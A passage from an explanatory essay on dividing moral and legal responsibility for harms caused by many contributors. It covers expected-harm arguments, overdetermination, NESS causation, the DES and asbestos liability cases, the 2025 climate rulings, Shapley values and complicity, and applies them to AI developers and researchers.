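If the other shoppers are expected to buy about 112 chickens, with a standard deviation of 3, the next trigger is four standard deviations away. One more purchase then has almost no expected effect, and Budolfson's objection is correct. But if they are expected to buy about 124, one more purchase has more than three times the average effect. Once the standard deviation reaches 10, which is less than half the size of a crate, the position of the trigger hardly matters. So the objection holds only for a shopper who can predict demand closely and knows that it is far from a trigger.

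In 2020, Zach Barnett and Brian Hedden defended the expected-effects reply for many cases. Barnett argues that in a reasonably competitive election, a voter's chance of deciding the result is usually large enough to justify voting, given how many people the result affects. Hedden is more guarded and allows exceptions, such as when outcomes are infinitely good or bad and expected value gives no clear answer. There may also be no trigger if neighbouring outcomes are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal.

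The response *Brian Hedden on consequentialism and collective action* (2020) suggests that a person who cannot trigger a harm alone may still belong to a coalition just large enough to trigger it. Given suitable probabilities, a chance of belonging to such a coalition is also a chance of bringing about the harm. This argument covers more cases than Kagan's, but it brings back the groups that Parfit had tried to do without.

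### Can a harm have no trigger?

Kagan thinks that pain must have triggers too. Imagine a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim says that he is not in pain when all the switches are off, and that he is in pain when all of them are on. If turning on each switch left him feeling exactly as he did before, he would have to give the same answer every time. So at least one switch must change how he feels.

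Kagan suggests that the change may be slight, with the victim perhaps reporting mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10. The victim might miss this difference when comparing two neighbouring settings directly, but notice it when comparing each with no current. Since nobody knows which switches have this effect, everyone who turns one on risks making the pain worse.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky, who calls this the "Problem of Collective Harm", rejected Kagan's argument in 2011. Spiekermann explains the objection with a victim who is asked at each step whether the pain feels different from the step before and whether he is in pain. At two consecutive steps he says that it feels no different, but only at the second does he say that he is in pain. His answer about being in pain has changed even though he felt no difference between the two steps. Spiekermann concludes that Kagan has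 confused a change in what the victim reports with a change in what he experiences.

The disagreement is partly about whether pain has an exact amount. If a number measured how bad the pain was at each setting, the changes from all 1,000 switches would add up to the total, so they would average a thousandth of it and could not all be zero. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues similarly that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected effect is much the same either way. Spiekermann avoids this conclusion by denying that "feels equally painful" is transitive.

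Spiekermann still thinks the torturers act wrongly. Suppose the victim never notices one extra switch but always notices two. Each switch then belongs to many pairs that would make a noticeable difference. If both people in a pair might turn their switches on, and both might leave them off, he counts each person as contributing to expected harm. If 999 switches are already on and nobody can turn them off, the last person makes no such contribution. For a similar reason, he thinks it is not wrong to pour a pint of water into a natural flood that is already certain to devastate the land downstream.

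Parfit would disagree about the last switch, since he thinks it makes no difference whether the rest of the pain comes from people or from lightning. Philosophers have not settled this. *What Is the Point of Helping?* rejects Kagan's approach as untenable for Nefsky's reasons, but reports that some philosophers accept that nobody in such a case has a reason to act. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) argues that a good answer must first explain how one person's act can help bring about or prevent the result, and that objections to taking part in something harmful can add to that answer but cannot replace it.

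### Which argument each kind of contribution needs

An AI release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe raises none of the puzzles about pain. It will probably cause no harm, but if it causes a catastrophe, the effect will be obvious. Its expected harm is enough to show that it matters. Kagan notes that his correction about the day's total does not apply when each person has a fixed chance of triggering a harm regardless of what others do, and independent releases fit that description.

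Budolfson's objection is weaker here as well. The chance that a shopper affects a farm comes from dividing total production by total sales, so it may be wrong for a particular purchase. But an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a release is supposed to come from studying that model and its safeguards. A developer could still argue that its release is safer than average, but it would need evidence about the model itself, not just evidence of slack somewhere in the system.

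Small shares are more difficult. A product that weakens public trust a little could actually carry a small chance of serious harm. One more fabricated video might cause someone to refuse a vaccine or lose their savings, and such events have triggers even if nobody can identify them. For such harms, Kagan's reasoning and Shrader-Frechette's attention to risk are usually enough.

Gradual disempowerment resembles the torture machine. If organisations hand over their decisions to AI systems one at a time, there may be no single handover at which people lose control of their society. One answer is that control comes in degrees, so each handover removes a little of it, just as Parfit thinks each turn of a switch adds a little pain. Anyone who rejects this needs an argument like Spiekermann's about what several handovers do together. Both answers give an organisation some reason to hold back while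 other organisations are still free to choose. They differ over whether it has such a reason once everyone else's choice is fixed.

When a harm is overdetermined, the argument from expected harm works only if there is some doubt about what the other contributors will do. In the earlier example of 100 news products with a tipping point at 80, suppose each of the other companies decides independently whether to sell. One company's product makes the difference only if exactly 79 of the other 99 are on sale.

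| Chance that each other company sells | Chance that one more product tips the balance | Expected harm of that product |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | $1 billion |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| 95% | 1 in 14 million | $700 |
| 100% | 0 | $0 |

Parfit's 1988 argument is strong for the case in the first row, but by the third row the expected harm is less than the cost of almost any safeguard. These figures would be very different if the companies' decisions were linked, for example by a law or scandal that could make many of them withdraw at once. If every number of other sellers from 0 to 99 were equally likely, the expected harm would be $100 million, the same as when nobody knew the tipping point.

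In the last row, the effects of the single act give the company no reason to withdraw. Anyone who still thinks it should withdraw needs a different reason, such as Parfit's original principle about sets of acts, an earlier agreement among the companies, or the company's motives. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends accepting that there is no reason. It argues that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever one person does, the fault lies with them, and that person's sacrifice would achieve nothing.

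That reply works best for one careful company among 99 reckless ones. It is less convincing if all 100 companies are careful and each continues only because it is certain that the others will. Each company's prediction is correct, but together they do $10 billion of damage. The blog post accepts that a moral theory has a real problem if people can follow it successfully and still cause harm collectively. On Parfit's later view, each company should withdraw if there is even a slight chance that enough others will do the same, provided that it loses nothing by withdrawing. If it would lose something, as most companies would, it also needs some assurance that the others will withdraw.

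## Dividing responsibility for one catastrophe among many contributors

If all 100 companies go ahead and together do $10 billion of damage, a court may have to decide which of them caused it and how much each should pay. Courts have dealt with similar disputes over fires, drugs, asbestos and greenhouse gases.

### Finding a cause when no single act was needed

Lawyers usually start with the "but-for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This is the standard rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law on injuries. The test allows a harm to have many causes. If attackers need one developer's AI model to find a software flaw and another's to exploit it, both releases caused the attack. But the test implies that nobody caused a harm that is overdetermined. If 100 products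 contribute to the damage and 80 would have been enough, it would have happened without any one of them.

Courts have long rejected that result. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) describes the *Anderson* case, in which a railway company's fire and a second fire burned the same property. The second fire would have done all the damage alone, but the court still treated the railway as a cause. The Restatement adopts the same rule for acts that would each have been enough to cause the harm.

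That rule does not cover the 100 products, because no single product is enough to do the damage. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more general test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). That is, some group of the things that actually happened was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act. Any 80 of the products form such a group, since 80 are enough and 79 are not. Every product belongs to at least one group of 80, so under this test all 100 companies caused the damage.

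The group must also have actually produced the harm. If the railway's fire had arrived an hour after the other fire destroyed the property, it would not have been a cause, however fierce it was. Similarly, a developer whose model could have enabled an attack did not cause it if the attackers used only a competitor's model.

A comment in the Restatement reaches much the same result as Wright. In its example, three people lean on a car at the same time, and their combined force rolls it off a cliff. The lawyer Tory Weigand objects that this approach finds causation where a person's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. That is true of each of the 100 products, but rejecting the approach for that reason would mean that none of them caused the $10 billion of damage they did together.

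### When nobody can tell whose product did the harm

A company that caused a harm might owe all of the damages or only part. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer, who can then try to recover the other wrongdoers' shares. The usual justification is that people who cause a harm should not owe less because somebody else caused it too. If one wrongdoer is bankrupt, the loss falls on the others instead of the victim.

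California's courts have applied this rule even when only one of the defendants did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards another man, and a shot hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he hadn't caused it. Under the Restatement's version of this rule, the victim must sue everyone whose wrongful conduct might have caused the injury.

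In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, Judith Sindell blamed her malignant tumour on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could tell which one had made her mother's pills. Possibly none of the five companies involved in the appeal had made them.

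The court decided, by four votes to three, that each company should pay a proportion of the damages equal to its share of DES sales for preventing miscarriage. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not made the pills. One had already done so by showing that it began production after Sindell was born. Sindell also had to sue companies that together accounted for a "substantial" share of the market. She said that six or seven companies had made 90 percent of the drug.

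The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it probably did not cause the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Suppose a company sold 10 percent of the DES, and 1,000 women each suffered $1 million of harm. The company would pay each woman $100,000, or $100 million in all, which is about the total harm to the 100 or so women its pills injured.

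This averaging would not work for a single AI catastrophe. If ten developers split the damages for a disaster that one of them caused, nine would pay for harm they did not cause. Splitting the damages could still give developers the right incentives beforehand, as long as each one's share matched its share of the risk. Sales were a good guide to risk for DES because the pills were identical, but AI models differ. Under a market-share rule, a careful developer with half of all users but a tenth of the risk would pay five times too much.

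British courts have divided liability by risk instead of sales. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos dust, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. A single fibre may be enough to start the disease, so the workers could not show whose asbestos was to blame. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed them to sue any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased their risk. Each employer could be liable for all of the damages, according to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*.

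Four years later, in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. One of the other employers in the case was insolvent, so its share would go unpaid. Under this rule, if three employers had contributed equally to a £300,000 loss and one was insolvent, the victim would receive £200,000. Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma less than three months after the decision.

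In 2011 the UK Supreme Court applied the restored rule to an employer and to a local council that ran a school, each of which had caused only a small exposure. The employer had raised the victim's risk by about 18 percent and still had to pay in full. Law Gazette's *Negligence* reports the concern that this could have "draconian consequences" for an employer responsible for a small part of the exposure. But under *Barker*, the victim bore the loss when an employer went bankrupt.

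### Thousands of small contributors

In early pollution cases, courts rejected the excuse that one contribution is too small to matter. The Department of Justice's *Supplemental Brief for the United States* cites an 1879 New York case in which the owner of a boarding house was liable for the smell of sewage in a stream, although other homes and large hotels had polluted it too. In 1905 a federal court said that a polluter could be liable even if its contribution was "slight and scarcely appreciable".

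The U.S. Supreme Court case *Paroline v. United States* (2014) involved far more contributors. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child abuse, including two of a victim known as Amy. Thousands of people had viewed images of her, and knowing this caused her lasting harm. According to the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017), she asked Paroline for more than $3.4 million, the total cost of her treatment and lost income. Her losses would have been the same without him, so he argued that he owed nothing.

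The court rejected both positions. It called tests that look at contributors together "a kind of legal fiction", but thought they rested on sound principles. Without them, a person hurt by many wrongdoers would get no compensation, even though a person hurt by one would. Paroline therefore had to pay an amount that reflected his "relative role" and was more than a token sum.

Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought the law required proof of the loss Paroline himself had caused. He also doubted that judges could apply the majority's standard consistently, since trial courts that gave Amy less than her full losses had awarded from $50 to $530,000. One estimate put Paroline's share at 1 in 71,000, or $47. Even if that estimate was right, Amy would have had to collect from all 71,000 people to recover all her losses.

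The Restatement excuses some trivial contributions, but only when the harm is overdetermined, so a tiny act that was necessary for the harm still counts. A contribution is trivial if it "pales by comparison" with the others, but it is open to argument whether to compare it with each of the others or with their total. If 100 companies each add one unit of damage, each company's contribution is as large as any other's but pales beside the other 99 combined. The Supreme Court compared Paroline's contribution in both ways.

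This exception can also excuse a large part of the harm. Suppose one company adds 50 units of damage and 50 others add one unit each. Each small company could call its contribution trivial next to the large one, although the small companies together did half the damage. A court could avoid this by adding up all the contributions it was about to excuse.

### Two climate rulings in 2025

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE because melting ice threatened to flood his home. He wanted RWE to pay 0.47 percent of the cost of flood protection, matching his estimate of the company's share of global greenhouse gas emissions. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* reports that he later reduced the figure to 0.38 percent.

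The court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025, after almost ten years of proceedings, because the risk to his house was too low, at about 1 percent over 30 years according to the court's expert. But the judges said that a large emitter could be liable in principle. According to Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025), a small contribution could be enough if it was not negligible, even if the emissions were lawful. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) adds that the court saw nothing abusive in suing one company for a minimal share of the costs.

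Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* calls the findings on liability groundbreaking. Morgan Lewis is more cautious, pointing out that the findings do not bind other courts because the claim failed for another reason.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on countries' duties over climate change. It said that a country that suffers damage may bring a claim against one country that broke its obligations without suing all the others. To obtain compensation, the injured country must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its own damage. The court rejected some countries' argument that it was impossible to prove who had caused a particular harm when emissions came from everywhere, as well as others' argument that courts should presume causation.

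The court held that the wrong is a country's failure to meet its obligations, such as regulating its companies, and not the emissions themselves. A country can be responsible for such a failure even if nobody has shown that the failure caused damage. The opinion is not binding and gives no formula for dividing compensation.

Neither ruling defines how small a negligible share is, but both make it harder to argue that a share of less than 1 percent can never count. In the original AI example, each of the 200 releases accounts for 0.5 percent of the total risk, which is more than RWE's share of emissions. The comparison is imperfect because RWE's emissions certainly mixed with everyone else's, whereas an AI release can carry a risk without contributing to the catastrophe that occurs.

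### Two ways to calculate responsibility

Computer scientists and economists have proposed more exact measures of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with the example of an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, the result depended on each of the six majority voters. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, the result didn't depend on any single voter, but it would be odd to say that nobody was responsible for it.

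Their solution is to count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before an act made the difference. If that number is N, the degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (N + 1)

In the 6–5 election, N is 0, so each majority voter has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. These figures add up to 6 in the close election and about 1.8 in the unanimous one, since the measure does not require them to add up to 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

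The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, instead divides the total among the contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add when contributors arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the 11–0 election, the sixth vote secures the victory. Each of the 11 voters is equally likely to be sixth, so each has a value of 1/11. In the 6–5 election, each of the six majority voters has a value of 1/6.

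Suppose attackers use models from three developers to shut down a power grid, causing $6 billion of damage. Developer A's model plans the attack. B's and C's models break into the control system at the same moment, though either could have done so alone. The attack therefore needed A's model and one of the other two.

Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns A a responsibility of 1 because the attack would have failed without A's model. B and C each have a responsibility of 1/2 because either one's model would have been decisive if the other's had been absent.

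For the Shapley value, there are six possible orders of arrival:

| Order | Developer whose arrival makes the attack possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A makes the attack possible in four of the six orders, while B and C each do so in one. Their values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so A would pay $4 billion and the others $1 billion each. If a court instead divided the bill in proportion to Chockler and Halpern's figures, A would pay $3 billion and the others $1.5 billion each.

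The two measures differ more clearly when the three developers play identical roles.

| Models the attack needs | Responsibility of each developer (Chockler and Halpern) | Shapley value of each developer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Any one | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each of the three developers always has a Shapley value of 1/3 because they are interchangeable and the shares must add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern's measure falls as the attack becomes more overdetermined. The Shapley value is therefore better for dividing a bill, while their measure is better for describing how close each developer came to making the difference.

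In the example of 100 news products with a tipping point at 80, each company has a responsibility of 1/21, because 20 others would have to withdraw before its product became decisive. Its Shapley value is 1/100 of the damage, or $100 million. That figure stays the same if each added product does more damage than the last, although any one company could then have prevented $199 million of damage by withdrawing. Like other ways of sharing a total, the Shapley value can mislead someone deciding what to do, as Parfit's example of the trapped miners showed.

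Neither calculation considers whether a developer was careless. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They account for knowledge in a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is roughly the responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

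By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe has a degree of blame of about 1 in 10,000, even if nothing happens. Chockler and Halpern suggest that what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know. If so, a developer could not reduce its blame by neglecting to test its model.

### Does blame shrink when more people contribute?

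In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for a decision when many officials contributed to it. This problem can also arise within an AI company. One team trains a model, another tests it, a third builds the filters, and executives approve the release. If each makes a minor mistake, everyone may have a reasonable excuse even though the company as a whole was reckless. Holding the company liable gives victims someone to sue, but it may not give any employee a strong reason to check how the teams' work fits together. A company can reduce this problem by making one person responsible in advance for the whole release.

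Another dispute is whether adding contributors necessarily reduces each one's blame. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that it does not, because assigning responsibility to one person does not leave less for the others. It would be strange, for example, to hold each of Parfit's two gunmen only half responsible for the murder.

Blame doesn't have a fixed total to be divided among contributors, because each person's blame depends on what they did, what they knew and what else they could have done. People may expect a fixed total because compensation has to stop at the victim's total loss. Suppose a developer releases a model that it knows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. It takes the same risk whether it is one of five developers or one of 50. If its blame fell as others joined in, each developer would have a better excuse as the total risk grew.

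A company that adds one unit of damage can reasonably be blamed less than one that adds 100, because it has done less. It is harder to say how blame should change when extra contributors make the harm certain. A company that knows its withdrawal would change nothing has less reason to withdraw, so it might deserve less blame for continuing. But that reduction would depend on what the company knew about the others, not just on how many there were.

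### Paying for a risk before the catastrophe

All the rules for compensation assume that courts will still exist after the harm and that someone can pay. Suppose a developer worth $600 billion makes a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and, as in the earlier calculation, an expected harm of $600 million. The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $60 million. If a $100 million safeguard would remove the risk, the public would want the developer to buy it, but its shareholders would lose money on it. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the developer no further reason to prevent it.

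Dividing the damages differently would not solve the problem of developers going bankrupt and being unable to pay their shares. Under joint and several liability, careful developers that survived might have to pay the shares of careless ones that went bankrupt. Under proportional liability, victims would not receive those shares.

One alternative is to make developers pay for creating a risk, whether or not it leads to harm. *Barker* came close by treating the risk each employer had created as the damage it had to pay for, but a worker could claim only after becoming ill. The Hamm court went further. It took the view, Boxel-Woolf (2025) reports, that if a polluter refused to take preventive measures, a court could order it to pay its share of the costs before anyone had spent the money.

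Lliuya still lost because the danger to his own house was too small, and most people threatened by an AI catastrophe would have the same problem. If the 200 releases carry a 2 percent risk of a catastrophe that kills a million of the world's 8 billion people at random, each person's risk of dying is 1 in 400,000. No individual could show much of a threat, so a public body would have to bring the claim on everyone's behalf. The International Court of Justice allows something similar for climate obligations that countries owe to the whole world. A country that has suffered no damage can demand that another stop breaking such an obligation, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

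The public body would also need to prove how much risk a developer had created, which is the same measurement problem as in a risk budget. It would be easier to prove that the developer had skipped a required test or safeguard. A court could then impose a penalty without knowing the exact probability of harm, much as police can fine a speeding driver who has not hit anyone. If the court instead charged the developer for expected harm, the money could go into a fund for future victims, and the law would have to prevent developers from paying twice for the same risk.

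Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose the release with an expected harm of $600 million also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor incident through the same flaw. The extra damages for that incident would have to be $60 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal the expected harm. The developer could afford that, and the court would still exist to collect it. But the developer would pay nothing beforehand if the catastrophe came without a smaller incident first.

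## Whether a negligible share excuses a developer or a researcher

Courts can divide liability after a catastrophe, but a developer planning a release, or a graduate considering a developer's job offer, has to decide beforehand whether to take part. People who take part usually give one of three excuses.

The first argument is that their contribution is too small to matter. Cancelling one of the 200 releases barely changes the total risk, and each engineer accounts for only a small part of one release. The second is that somebody else would do the work anyway. AI companies have many applicants and several competitors, so a person or company that refused would give up its place without making anyone safer. The third is that taking part reduces the total risk, because a careful developer takes business from careless competitors or invents safeguards that they copy.

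The three excuses need different evidence. A developer or researcher who says their share of the harm is negligible concedes some harm and needs an estimate of how much. One who says others would do the same work anyway is claiming to add no harm, however dangerous the work is, and needs evidence about what competitors and other applicants would do. One who says that taking part reduces the harm needs evidence that it displaces something worse or changes how others behave. The last two claims can't both be fully true, because if a developer's withdrawal would change nothing, its participation isn't making the world safer.

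### How small is too small?

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, which is an expected harm of 800,000 deaths. A researcher whose work accounts for a thousandth of that chance raises the probability by only 1 in 10 million, but this still adds 800 expected deaths. As in Kagan's argument about chickens, we can't tell whether a low probability excuses someone without multiplying it by the harm.

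The researcher could make the number look smaller by considering one afternoon's work at a time. Spiekermann discusses the same reasoning about carbon emissions. A short pleasure drive may do no noticeable harm, but John Broome calculates that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life. It likewise makes sense to assess a job over all the years someone expects to spend in it.

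Replacement by someone else, and doubt about whether the work raises or lowers the risk, can change the result a great deal.

| Assumption | Expected deaths the researcher adds |
|---|---|
| Nobody else would have done the work | 800 |
| A replacement would have added 90 percent as much risk | 80 |
| A replacement would have added 10 percent more risk | −80 |
| No replacement, with a 60 percent chance that the work raises the risk and a 40 percent chance that it lowers it equally | 160 |
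| The same doubt, with 90 percent replacement | 16 |

At the $6 million per death in Adler's example, 16 deaths come to $96 million, far more than most researchers earn. But if the catastrophe would kill a million people instead of everyone, the figure in the last row falls to 0.002 deaths, or $12,000. The first excuse is therefore weak when the risk is extinction, but it can be reasonable for smaller disasters.

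Benefits count too. If the release would also save 500,000 lives through new medicines, the researcher's thousandth is 500 lives, and the net harm falls from 800 deaths to 300. With 90 percent replacement, the net harm would be 30 deaths, because most of the medicines, like most of the danger, would have arrived anyway. Replacement that applies equally to harms and benefits reduces the net harm but doesn't turn it into a net benefit. A researcher who discounts the danger for replacement but takes full credit for the medicines has miscalculated.

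Even inside AI companies, people are often unsure whether their work raises or lowers the risk. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic says the overall effect of speeding up AI development on risk is not obvious. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states and bring advanced AI before computer hardware becomes plentiful enough to accelerate progress further.

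Doubt about whether the work raises or lowers the risk reduces the estimate of harm, but it also makes finding out more valuable. In the fourth row of the table, a researcher who stays out adds no deaths, while one who could find out first and join only if the work lowered the risk would prevent 320 deaths on average. In practice nobody can learn this for certain, but even partial evidence would be worth a good deal of effort.

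### Would someone else do it?

Glover observed that most people do not take this excuse very seriously, but it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) gives the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that another chemist would accept.

MacAskill (2014) gives the fullest defence in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm, imagining Sophie, who works for a petrochemical company and gives most of her salary to charity. If her replacement would have caused at least as much pollution, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off.

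MacAskill compares her to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captain is about to kill 20 people but will spare 19 of them if Jim shoots the other one. Williams used the case to argue against utilitarianism, but MacAskill points out that even Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

MacAskill does not extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards. He is also more cautious about a trader whose speculation on wheat hurts the poor. A replacement would make different trades and hurt different people, so the trader harms some people who would otherwise have been fine. MacAskill thinks this is acceptable only if the harm is an unintended side effect and the trader either does less damage than the replacement or does much more good with the money. The risk of human extinction is closer to the petrochemical case, since everyone bears it whoever builds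 the model. His argument therefore applies to AI if the claim about replacement is true.

The argument that someone else would do the job anyway often fails, at least in part. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* had applied it to banking, where plenty of applicants compete for each job. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) retreats from this position and apologises for having presented the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Employers sometimes fail to fill a post. The person they choose is usually their best candidate, and so probably better at the harmful parts of the job than the runner-up. The runner-up also goes on to do something else, which may be good or bad. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the person who takes the job still adds a large amount of harm.

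Basic economics gives a similar answer. When one person refuses to do a kind of work, pay rises slightly, which attracts some new workers and leads employers to hire fewer people. If workers and employers respond equally strongly to pay, each refusal reduces employment by half a job. People who refuse are almost fully replaced only where many qualified people are waiting for jobs or employers will pay almost any salary. AI companies may well pay almost any salary for a few scarce specialists, but a large offer often just hires someone away from a competitor.

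Governments use the same excuse when they sell weapons. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen cites the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond, who argued that if Britain did not sell arms, someone else would. Christensen replies that such sales often do harm the regime's victims, because a rival supplier might deliver later, charge more or offer worse weapons. Likewise, a competitor that takes over an AI developer's customers may need months to match the developer's models, and that delay has some value for safety.

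### Taking part without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable even if someone else would have done the same thing in their place. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his Complicity Principle, under which people who intentionally participate in a group's wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. Their intention to do their part in a joint project connects them to the harm.

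Kutz's main example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which 8,000 airmen flew in about 1,000 planes. With 999 planes, just as many people would have died. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, does not think anyone should accuse an individual airman of homicide. But he thinks each airman, unlike someone who stayed home in Iowa, has a permanent moral connection to the deaths. In his view, each airman owes regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active work for peace.

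Two of Kutz's other cases are closer to AI research. In one, an engineer designs control modules that he has reason to believe his company also puts into land mines. In the other, Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, which will probably use the technology she works on in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot confine her intention to the lab.

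Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology, because someone good at self-deception might sincerely believe the narrow description. She asks instead whether the description is coherent, given the rules and aims that define the person's role. An AI tester might say, "I only measure what the model can do." But if the company uses those measurements to approve releases, approving releases is part of the job's purpose, whatever the tester feels about it.

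Others doubt that complicity can exist without causation. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices do make a difference, but through what the main wrongdoer does. Bazargan-Forward, in *Complicity*, holds that an account based on causation fits most familiar cases, but that some liability comes from how people's agency is related. The dispute may not matter for the Dresden airmen, because they count as causes under the NESS test for overdetermined harms.

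Kutz's principle applies better to colleagues at one company than to five competing companies, which don't intend any joint project. It also applies only if the project is wrong. A researcher who thinks the company's work is justified on balance will deny being complicit, and the argument then has to return to the risks and benefits. Still, under the principle, a researcher can't conclude from "I could be replaced" that the work is "no concern of mine".

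### Fairness and "what if everyone did this?"

A developer can also wrong its competitors without adding to the total risk. Suppose five developers share a budget of 1,000 units of risk. One of them uses 400, and the others cut back to 150 each to keep within the limit. The public is in no more danger than planned, but the first developer has exploited the others' restraint. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued for a duty of fair play, under which people who benefit from a scheme of mutual restraint should do their part in it.

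Robert Nozick objected that people can't create duties for others simply by benefiting them. If neighbours start a public entertainment system and take turns running it, someone who merely overheard it does not owe them a day's work. A developer that never agreed to the budget could say something similar. The fairness argument is also weak where nobody is holding back, so it supports keeping to a joint limit much more strongly than acting alone before there is one.

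The question "What if everyone did this?" can be asked even when no scheme exists. The original five developers create a total risk of 2 percent, and 50 such developers would create 18 percent. If that is intolerable, the practice fails the test even for a developer whose own share is small.

An old objection is that the test also condemns harmless choices, such as becoming an AI safety researcher, because if everyone did that, nobody would grow food. Defenders answer that the test should apply to a person's reason for acting, such as "do useful work that too few people are doing", which everyone could safely act on.

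But the result then depends on how the policy is worded. Under the policy "release a dangerous model if competitors would release an equally dangerous one anyway", all developers will release if they expect the others to, and none will if they expect restraint. Everyone follows the policy in both cases, so the question of what would happen if everyone followed it has no single answer. David Lyons went further in 1965, arguing that once the description of an act includes everything that affects the outcome, the test gives the same result as judging each act by its own effects.

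Following the test can also be a mistake when others will not comply. Everyone would be safer if all developers paused, but it does not follow that one should pause while the rest take its customers. The test is more useful for choosing which common rule to support than for deciding what to do without one.

### Does taking part make the total smaller?

In the 200-release example, each of the five developers contributes about 0.4 percentage points of risk over the decade. If the most careful one left and its rivals took on 90 percent of its risk, the total would fall by only 0.04 points. Staying therefore lowers the total if the developer's influence reduces the risk from the other four by more than 2.5 percent. If competition from it also speeds the others up and makes them 5 percent riskier, its influence has to reduce their risk by more than 7.5 percent. If rivals would take on none of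 its risk and its presence doesn't speed them up, the threshold is 25 percent. If rivals would take over its business at twice the risk, staying lowers the total even if it has no influence on them.

So the third excuse can be true, and the influence it requires is not absurdly large. In its February report, Anthropic says it hopes to have such influence by making safeguards cheap enough for competitors to adopt, publishing what it learns about its own models, and advising governments with the credibility of a leading developer. The company lists methods that it says other researchers now use widely, and says it does not want to stay at the frontier "at all costs".

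The report concludes that the company's work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", with the caveat that the effects of acceleration are hard to analyse. Webull, an investment platform, says that the August report reached the same conclusion but allowed that it could change as models improve. Without figures, it is hard for an outsider to check these verdicts or the company's risk ratings.

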